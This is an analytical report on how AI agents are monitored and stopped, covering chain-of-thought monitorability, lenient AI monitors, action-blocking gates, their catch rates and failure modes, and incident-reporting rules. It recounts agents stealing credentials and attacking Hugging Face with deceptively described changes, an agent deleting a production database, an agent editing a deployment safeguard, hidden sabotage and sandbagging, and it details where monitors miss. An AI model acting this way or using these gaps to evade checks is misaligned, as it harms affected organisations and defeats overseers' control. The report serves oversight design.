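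The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the math problems before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

The argument became public in early September. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra could apparently solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men co-wrote the 2025 paper that had called the chance to monitor AI reasoning fragile.

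They disagree less than this exchange suggests. A few days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that training has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes research can reverse some of this.

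People disagree more about the cause. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its work through some of the same layers several times before writing the next word, but adds that some people have read too much into it. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in the model's design don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

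OpenAI's main defense is that Astra behaves better, so there is less to catch. It points out that the worst monitoring results come from tests that told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol on the simulated coding tasks. But OpenAI identified misalignment in those tasks by judging the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved exactly as before. Astra also did much better in tests that score actions directly. In simulated office work without extra instructions, it caused unwanted outcomes in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for Sol. So its behavior probably did improve, though the flags aren't a reliable measure of how much.

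Detection depends heavily on what else the monitor can see. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with the full transcript caught every successful attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also took conspicuous actions, so a monitor with their full transcripts could probably have caught them even without seeing their reasoning. Deliberately poor work is much harder to detect because it looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming on tests.

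OpenAI also had Astra attempt hidden sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems. A specialized monitor with access to full transcripts caught almost all of it, but OpenAI had set that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The system OpenAI uses in practice pages the security team only for alerts that justify it, and it sometimes gave the sabotage a lower priority. Hugging Face's tools failed in much the same way in July, when they registered the attack but paged nobody.

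### AI readers that judge other agents leniently

An AI reader can understand what an agent did and still excuse it. During the investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had an AI reader report on an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. The agent had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The report didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lie by either reader.

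METR had seen something similar in its January test. Most monitors described the runs well, but fairly often one detected the unrelated activity and rated it not suspicious enough to flag.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated their own actions as safer or more correct when asked in the conversation where they had just taken them than when asked in a new one. In one setting, this made a model acting as a monitor five times as likely to approve code in which it had put a security flaw after reading malicious instructions. The bias was much weaker, or absent, for actions that came from another model or a person. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

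A developer can avoid most of this bias by having the monitor judge each action in a fresh conversation. But the lenient readers at OpenAI were already separate from the agents they read about, so this bias probably doesn't explain their reports.

A reader from another developer might be stricter, but the evidence is thin. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked whether a judge favored text from its own model family. In one test on text by a small Qwen model, a larger Qwen model scored 0.840 and a DeepSeek model scored 0.857, so the shared family gave no advantage. The test was narrow, used a small model as the writer, and didn't involve excusing misconduct.

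The better argument for an outside model is that it may make different mistakes. A second filter works best when it catches what the first monitor misses, and two models from the same company probably miss more of the same things. But developers are reluctant to let a rival's model read their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI's models for monitoring GPT-5 with its reasoning visible. A developer could avoid that problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but if that model is much weaker than the agent, it will miss more. In METR's test, more capable monitors caught more.

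Taking part of the judgment away from the reader may help more. The reader would report only facts, such as which credential the agent used, whose system it entered and who had approved the access, and a fixed rule would determine whether to raise an alert. Under a rule that agents can't authorize one another, approval from the message board would not have counted as an excuse.

### What an outsider lacks and what it can add

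Outsiders often can't tell what an agent was allowed to do. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch, a separate copy of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI's monitor flagged this at severity 3. But the user had asked for this deployment, and whether they had the authority to waive the safeguard depends on company rules that may not be in the transcript.

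If the outside body knows which credentials each agent may use, it can raise an alert whenever an agent uses any other, without guessing at the agent's intentions. This rule would have flagged the token at PocketOS and the Hugging Face credentials in July, but not the change to the deployment script if Astra had permission to edit that file.

Knowing the context isn't enough either. The responders of 27 June knew it and still let the evaluation continue. People who need a result have a reason to accept an innocent explanation. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user knows the task best but also wants it finished. An outside reviewer doesn't need the result, but it also loses little from a false alarm, and the staff will stop cooperating if it interrupts them too often.

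Outsiders can also compare companies. According to The Decoder, METR's inspection of four developers documented dozens of incidents, while each company mostly sees its own. A behavior that looks like a quirk in one company's agents may be common, or one company may have a problem that the others have solved.

The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts in which nine models from two developers attempted the same 71 hacking tasks. It found that one model had refused to do the work in at least 30% of its attempts, which could not be seen from the success rates alone. Some models also gradually gave up on hard tasks, while the newest ones hardly ever did.

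Comparing groups of runs can reveal problems that nobody has thought to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that looks for behavior much more common in one group of runs than in others and shows it to a person. The tool doesn't need a list of known misconduct. If agents in one evaluation kept writing unusual file names into a package store and agents elsewhere didn't, the tool might lead someone to the message board.

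An outside body can't directly compare the figures that companies publish, because each developer has its own monitor and severity scale. OpenAI also recently increased the number of categories it tracks from six to eleven. The outside body would have to run the same monitor at the same setting at every company, and measure its catch rate at each with planted test cases. Even then, a company could have more flags only because it gives its agents riskier work. The institute avoided this problem by giving every model the same tasks, which an outside body can do in a test but not with a company's daily work.

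## Blocking an action before it happens

A check can block an action only if some mechanism holds the action until a verdict arrives. That mechanism must sit at a point the action has to pass through, but the judging can happen elsewhere. For example, a program on a laptop can hold a delete request while a model on another continent evaluates it, provided the program won't release the request without an answer.

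### Where an action can wait

The PocketOS agent's request could have been blocked at four points. The model wrote it on its host's servers, the harness executed it, the company's network carried it with a token attached, and Railway deleted the database.

The developer, or a cloud company it works with, controls the servers that host the model. A check there can use the instructions, the transcript and the raw chain of thought, and it receives the model's request for an action before anything else does. The servers can also end a run by not answering, because the agent can't take another step without the model, though a command that is already running will continue. Anthropic is moving its check for Claude Code to the server. *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, explains that the server can review actions in the same exchange in which the model requests them,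 and the program on the user's machine then enforces the decision. A server-side check can cover all of a model's customers at once, but it has little information about what a command will change on a customer's machine, and it can't cover a model that someone has downloaded. An outside body could run a check here only if the developer invited it to, and it would be reading customers' work.

Most existing blocking checks run in the harness, which is controlled by both the company that makes it and the deployer who configures it. A check there receives the exact command and the conversation that led to it, but usually not the raw chain of thought. It can't track everything a command does, because a script it approves once may carry out a thousand steps. Outsiders can already install checks here. Some harnesses offer hooks, which call another program before each action, and Apollo Research's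 monitor uses them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes how the institute's evaluation software also submits tool calls to an approver. But whoever controls the machine can usually reconfigure the harness or remove the check.

The deployer controls the network and the credentials. When a developer uses its own agents, the developer is also the deployer. A network gateway can block every destination that isn't on a list, without any information about the task. The destination and amount of data are visible at the gateway, but encryption usually hides the content. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations, with independent firewalls and controls meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits.

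Credentials allow finer control. Abdelwahab explains that a Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project. The token that the PocketOS agent found covered the whole account. If it had covered only staging, Railway should have refused to delete anything in production. A deployer can also keep powerful credentials in a gateway, which attaches one to a request only after the request passes a check. The agent never holds the credential. An outside body could run such a gateway. It could also issue credentials that expire every hour, and stop an agent by not renewing them.

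The last place to block an action is the system the agent is acting on, where the system's owner controls the checks. Railway received a valid token and a delete request, but not the agent's instructions or reasons, so it treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script. A check here works against any agent, including one running on downloaded model weights, and it still works after every earlier check has failed. No outside body could check the requests sent to every database provider and website, but it could test which providers offer an undo period, or guard a few of the most important systems, such as the store that holds a developer's model weights.

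As with records, access is simplest for agents that a developer uses internally, because a single agreement could let an outside body block actions at any of these points.

### Three checks in use

**Claude Code's auto mode** first applies fixed rules. These allow read-only actions, because they change nothing, and most edits inside the working folder, because version control can restore the old file. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier.

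According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works in two stages. The first flags or allows an action with a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the action is flagged, the second stage reasons about it and decides again. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

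The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the verdict. A separate probe scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

Under **Codex's auto-review**, an agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a model reviews only the actions that need to cross its boundary, for example to reach the network or edit a file elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, which would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, went to the reviewing model, and it denied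 seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The sandbox greatly reduces the amount of reviewing needed, but the reviewer never examines what happens inside it. Auto-review might never have received the agents' posts on the July message board, because posting there needed no extra permissions.

**Watcher**, Apollo Research's commercial monitor, adds a check from outside the company that makes the agent. Fixed rules decide many cases. A cheap model scores the rest, and it can approve an action but not block it. A stronger model then scores the actions that weren't approved from 1 to 10, and the customer sets the scores at which Watcher asks a person or refuses. Apollo Research reports that the cheap model sends about 6% of actions to the stronger one, and that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 in daily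 use. According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, Watcher evaluates every tool call in Claude Code, but in Codex it can hold only the calls for which Codex asks permission.

Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's chain of thought, and neither does OpenAI's reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. GPT-6 Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning should therefore have little effect on these checks. An outside body could also run one with much less data than it would need to review whole runs. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model strategically hiding its intent may make a request that looks harmless. Auto-review was not built to catch that, so they recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well.

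Findings differ on whether a check should also read the agent's messages. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Apollo Research found that its monitor did worse without the agent's messages. The companies used different prompts and test cases, so an outside body would have to test which inputs work best on the agents it watches.

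### What the checks catch

| Check and test | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, 52 real overreaching actions | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% | As above |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers (August 2026) | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 93% | Not reported |
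| Auto-review, synthetic overreaching actions | 90.3% | 0.9% of real requests denied |
| Auto-review, synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 99.3% | As above |
| Watcher, synthetic actions of severity 8 to 10 | 92.9% | None of severity 1 to 3 |
| Watcher Lite, the same test | 88.4% | Under 1% of severity 1 to 3 |

The rows don't show which product is best, because each company tested on different cases. The figures also come from companies with something to promote. Apollo Research has the most direct interest, since it sells Watcher. It built the test cases and chose Watcher's models and thresholds to do well on them, so 92.9% is probably somewhat optimistic. Apollo Research also works with the teams behind auto mode and auto-review, and it tested auto mode for Anthropic. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier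 version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

The worst figure in the table, a 17% miss rate, may be the most useful because it comes from real mistakes. It represents nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. Anthropic's current rules require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite.

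Harder cases can produce far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%), partly because some never reached the classifier. Even among the types of action the classifier reviews, it missed 70%. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and invented scenarios rather than a sample of daily work. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for an outside body to find out which cases produced a catch rate before accepting it.

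People also often fail to block dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so an owner who read every request would probably do much better. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who already approve every action carefully.

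### What the waiting costs

Apollo Research's technical description, *Watcher*, says that it resolves most safe actions in under two seconds. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, each waits two seconds, and 1% go to a person who needs ten minutes:

*300 actions × 2 seconds = 10 minutes*

*3 actions × 10 minutes = 30 minutes*

The checks add 40 minutes to the run, mostly because of three actions. That makes an eight-hour run 8% longer, which few people would mind if the agent works overnight, but it makes a one-hour run 67% longer. The ten-minute estimate holds only if someone is at their desk. If the request arrives at night, the agent may wait until morning.

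At the rates in OpenAI's example, the same run would lose much less time. About 22 of the 300 actions would go to the reviewer, which would take 43 seconds at two seconds each. Only about one run in 11 would wait for a person, adding an average of 54 seconds across all runs. A good sandbox saves more time than a faster checker could. A cheaper checker can also be slower. The Lite version of Watcher adds 1–3% to the cost of running an agent, against 3–5% for the standard version, but it adds a delay of 8–12%, against 6–8%.

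An outside body would find the staffing harder than the delay. At 200,000 runs a day, the volume assumed earlier for OpenAI's coding agents, three human approvals per run would take 100,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people on duty at all times. Even at the rate in OpenAI's example, the outside body would need about 125. OpenAI can manage because the approvers are the users, who know the task and are often already at the keyboard. An outside body would have to hire approvers, so it could handle approvals for only a very small class of actions.

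Asking users for approval less often may also improve their answers. Claude Code users approve nearly every request for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people think harder about occasional, substantive questions than about frequent requests to run commands.

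### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

The simplest way to decide which actions to hold is to sort them by type of tool. By default, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets agents read without approval but requires a person to approve anything that writes or deletes.

Separating reads from writes is easy but too coarse, because it groups edits to a file under version control, which anyone can reverse in a minute, with sent emails, which nobody can reverse. Whether a command does irreversible harm can also depend on the situation. In the version control system git, one common command discards all uncommitted changes, which is harmless if there are none. Claude Code therefore looks for uncommitted work before the classifier judges such a command. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or a private place.

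Whether auto mode blocks a deletion also depends on who created the target. Auto mode lets an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but by default it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began.

A deployer could sort actions roughly like this:

| If the action goes wrong | Examples | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user can undo it in minutes | Editing a file under version control; running tests | Let it run and review a sample afterwards |
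| Someone can undo it within a known period | Deleting a database that the provider keeps for 48 hours | Let it run, and make sure someone reviews it within that period |
| Undoing it takes work from other people | Overwriting a shared code history; restarting a service that colleagues use | Automatic blocking check |
| Nobody can undo it | Publishing private data; sending money; deleting the only copy | Automatic blocking check, then a person |
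| It makes later harm harder to notice or stop | Turning off logs; widening the agent's own permissions | The same, even if someone could easily reverse it |

Judging by reversibility alone would give the wrong answer for the last row. Someone can switch a log back on in seconds, but the entries it missed are gone, and people may not know to investigate. On Apollo Research's severity scale, such actions count as a loss of control over the agent. Creating an unmonitored agent with broad permissions scores 8 out of 10, while exposing credentials, sending money or destroying production data beyond recovery scores 9.

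It can also make sense to block a step because of what is likely to come next. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing by itself, but if hostile text has just taken control of the agent, its next step may be to send the passwords away, which can't be undone. Apollo Research tells its monitor to score the expected harm in such cases, but only when the likely harm clearly outweighs the benefit of continuing.

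Anyone who sorts actions this way has to test whether the undo works. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware) also reported that Railway had a wider 48-hour undo period, but that period may not have covered every deletion. On 18 June, a Railway customer who was trying to remove empty duplicate projects from the command line deleted a live one by mistake. In the customer's support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), Railway replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions from the dashboard. There were no backups, and the thread closed with no record of whether Railway recovered the data.

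Either the support reply was out of date or the new protection didn't cover every way of deleting a project. Either way, anyone who classed this deletion as reversible within 48 hours, based on the April announcement, would have been relying on protection that Railway's staff said didn't exist. An outside body that accepts an undo period in place of a block should have someone delete a test database by each available route and then restore it.

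### When the checker is down

Every blocking check will sometimes fail to give an answer, because a server is down, a model is overloaded or a connection breaks. Its designers have to decide in advance whether actions then go ahead or wait. Engineers call the first choice failing open and the second failing closed. Existing products differ:

| Check | What fails | What happens to the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
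| Claude Code's auto mode | The server reviews the session but returns no verdict | Claude Code refuses it, and can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict |
| Watcher | The grading model fails or takes too long | A person decides, unless the customer has chosen to refuse or allow |
| Watcher | The program on the user's machine doesn't answer | It waits about ten seconds, or up to two minutes during a start or update, and then Watcher refuses it |
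| Watcher | The grading server is repeatedly out of reach | For a minute at a time, it goes to the agent's own permission prompt |
| Cisco's DefenseClaw | Its gateway is out of reach | DefenseClaw allows it by default |

The DefenseClaw entry comes from Cisco's *Fail modes*, which also describes a setting that makes the product strict. The default keeps Cisco's outages from interrupting the customer's work, but people may be slow to notice that the protection is gone because their work can continue without it.

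Allowing every action during an outage is especially risky with agents because they can cause one, as they did with Artifactory in July. A checker that failed open under the same load would have stopped checking when the agents were busiest.

A checking service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If every action is refused while it is down, every agent stops, including agents that are repairing a customer's system or defending a network. Staff who lose a day's work this way will ask for a switch that turns the check off. Watcher offers one if the customer's administrators allow it. On a Mac, a user can give a reason and suspend the grading for one, four or eight hours. Fixed rules that deny an action or require a person's approval still apply.

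When the checker is down, sorting actions by reversibility works better than applying one rule to all of them. The harness lets reversible actions go ahead, saving them for later review, and holds irreversible ones until the checker is back. Most of the agent's work continues, and an outage can't let through the actions the check is meant to stop. The sorting rules have to run on the same machine as the agent so that they still work when the connection fails.

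### One action, the whole run, or the credentials

After blocking an action, Claude Code and Codex both give the agent the reason and tell it to find a safer way, so a wrong block usually loses the agent only one attempt. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, a run of 300 harmless actions would have about one wrong block. If each wrong block ended the run, few long runs would finish.

An agent that keeps asking for forbidden actions shouldn't get unlimited attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Watcher brings in a person after 2 denials in a row, or after 10 since a person last took part.

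These limits work best when a person is present. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the run continue. That suits a customer whose overnight job hits a harmless obstacle. An outside body would probably want runs by powerful internal agents to end at the limit, because 20 blocked actions in one night are a warning sign.

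Pausing the whole run is better than blocking a single action when that action shows that something is wrong with the agent itself. An agent that tries to use another company's stolen credential has gone far outside its task, and blocking only that login leaves it free to do other things with what it has learned. A pause also gives a reviewer time to read the whole run. However, a pause disrupts more work when the alarm is false, and in July, pausing one agent would have left hundreds of others holding the same credentials.

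Responders can stop a whole group of agents by revoking the credentials they share, even without knowing where all the agents are running. This works poorly if harmless agents depend on the same credential. OpenAI had given many research workloads one shared login for Artifactory, so it couldn't lock out the attackers without also locking out the other workloads. It has since removed the shared login from new workloads. If each run has its own short-lived credential, responders can cut off one run without affecting the others.

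A delay before an action takes effect, like Railway's 48 hours, avoids most of these drawbacks. The agent keeps working, and a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. Deployers can add a delay themselves if their suppliers don't offer one, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or collecting deletion requests in a queue that runs once a day. The method fails when the agent needs the result at once, or when nobody checks the queue.

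A system can also stop a run when people don't respond to an alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't answer within a short time. It is also working on tools that halt every run of a given task, agent or workload. During the July attack, an automatic stop triggered by unanswered pages would have helped only if an alert had first reached OpenAI.

### Who should run the gate

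An outside body could run the gate itself, so that each held action waits for a verdict from its servers. Or it could set the rules and verify that the developer follows them when running the gate. Watcher shows that both are technically possible, since customers' actions can be graded either on Apollo Research's servers or on the customer's own. In both versions, administrators can lock the settings so that individual users can't weaken them, but those administrators work for the customer.

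When a model checks each action, it matters little for speed whether the developer or an outside body runs it. A message to another company's servers and back usually takes a fraction of a second, and the model takes longer than that to read the action wherever it runs. But if people have to approve the action, the outside body's staff will be slower than the developer's because they first have to learn what the task was.

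Outages matter much more because, if the outside body ran the gate for four developers, one failure could halt the agents of all four at once. An organization that employs a few dozen researchers would have to operate like an infrastructure company, with spare servers, engineers on call and probably a contract that promised a certain level of service.

Security is another reason to put the gate on the developer's side. A remote gate would attract thieves for the same reasons as an outside store of transcripts, and anyone who broke in could also approve a harmful action or stop a company's agents altogether. However, the developer's staff or a powerful agent might change a local gate's rules.

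Whoever runs the gate has to answer for its mistakes. Suppose there are 200,000 runs a day with 300 actions each, and the gate holds only one action in 1,000 for checking. That is still 60,000 checks a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.4% would mean 240 wrongly blocked actions. The real number would probably be higher, because actions that look risky are harder to judge. If the outside body runs the gate, it is responsible for each of those blocks, some of which will delay urgent repairs. It also shares the blame for every harmful action it approves. An evaluator in that position would have to report publicly on how well its own gate had worked, which is the conflict of interest that independence was supposed to avoid.

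With a local gate, the developer answers for individual verdicts and the outside body answers for the rules. This is the better arrangement for nearly all actions, provided the outside body can verify several things:

- **The rules are the agreed ones.** The gate regularly sends the outside body a fingerprint of its rules.
- **The record is complete.** The gate writes each verdict, override and outage to the protected store proposed earlier for transcripts.
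- **The gate works.** The outside body submits harmless test actions that the gate ought to block.
- **Nothing important bypasses it.** The credentials for actions that nobody can undo are available only through the gate.

The condition on credentials would have mattered most in July, when OpenAI's evaluations ran without auto-review. If agents can get the credentials needed for dangerous actions only through the gate, a team that launches an evaluation without the check will find that its agents can't take those actions. The team then has a reason to install the check, even if the outside body hasn't noticed that it's missing. This covers only credentials that the developer issues. It would not have stopped agents from using Hugging Face credentials they found on the internet, so the network also needs a gate that refuses unapproved destinations.

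For a few actions, it would be worth waiting for the outside body's approval. Turning off a monitor, changing the gate's rules and copying model weights out of the developer's network are rare and usually planned ahead, so an hour's delay would do little harm, and a small staff could read each request carefully. The developer could still stop any agent on its own, and would need the second approval only to let one of these actions go ahead. If the outside body were unreachable, only that action would have to wait, and the company's other agents would keep working. For emergencies, the developer could keep an override that alerts the outside body as soon as someone uses it.

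## Who may order a stop

The technical means to stop an agent and the right to use them often belong to different people. An engineer on night duty may be able to end any job on a cluster, but need a manager's approval before ending an expensive training run. An embedded evaluator might also have a login that can end runs, but using it would breach the evaluator's agreement with the developer.

### What evaluators may do when something alarms them

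No agreement that developers and evaluators have publicly described lets an outside body halt a run. An evaluator that sees something alarming can only report it, and what happens next depends on who receives the report.

The fastest way for an outside evaluator to get a run stopped is to tell the staff responsible for it. METR's six people at Anthropic work in the company's offices, so they could probably reach the owner of a suspicious run within minutes. An owner who agrees can end the run soon afterwards, but if the owner lets it continue, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June, the evaluator has to find someone more senior.

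The board could be the one to order a stop. Transluce's findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but those findings come from a six-week study, and directors normally meet on a schedule. During an incident, an evaluator would need the phone number of a director who was on call and could order a stop alone.

Publishing findings puts more pressure on a company, but is far too slow to stop an agent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

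An evaluator could also warn a government. METR is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so it should know whom to call, but it may not be free to tell them everything. In late November the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the evidence it had redacted from METR's study of Anthropic's research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An evaluator would presumably need Anthropic's permission, or a legal right that overrides the contract, to show an official the same evidence.

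Employees have somewhat more protection. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so it is doubtful whether the law protects them.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began when Anthropic's chief executive publicly committed the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." Their role is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models, but it does not include stopping anything.

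This remedy is modest compared with the danger Amodei describes in his essay. He warns that within 6–12 months a group of agents like July's might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He mainly proposes slowing the development of more capable models, with evaluators confirming that companies take enough time over safety. That might prevent such an attack, but it would not help anyone stop one already under way.

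OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September. In November, OpenAI announced its four agreements and presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

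1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

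The second and fourth layers are responsible for getting problems fixed, while the outside evaluator only assesses. The evaluator could still bypass a company's managers by going to the fourth layer, if the committee agreed to take urgent calls.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

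Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they may get a chilly response from the White House. A federal law could also replace existing state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

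### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules require, or soon will require, developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2025, the **EU AI Act** has required companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report. It is due within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines, until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

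**California's SB 53**, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

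The next table shows how each deadline would have applied to the July attack if all the rules had been in force and had covered it, and if OpenAI had noticed the first theft from Hugging Face immediately, at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due by | State of the attack by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 12 July, 04:38 | By Hugging Face's clock, agents have controlled several clusters for about 6 hours |
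| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 13 July, 04:38 | Agents have taken the private source code and have less than 10 hours left |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 14 July, 04:38 | Over for 14 hours |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 16 July, 04:38 | Over for two and a half days |
| SB 53, other critical incidents | 15 days | 26 July, 04:38 | Over for more than 12 days |

The first two rows are generous, because the attack did not put lives at immediate risk and, as far as anyone has reported, did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The comparison also assumes that the developer notices the incident at once. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, so even an instant report would have come a week after the agents' last action.

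It isn't clear that any of these rules would have required a report. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents did that. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on a research prototype. But about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have been enough to bring the attack within the EU's rules.

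These deadlines suit the rules' purpose, which is to let officials learn from incidents and spot patterns across companies. A developer under attack should spend the first hours ending the attack, and a report written in those hours would probably contain mistakes. But an authority that first hears of an incident days later can't help stop it.

### Who can take a model out of use

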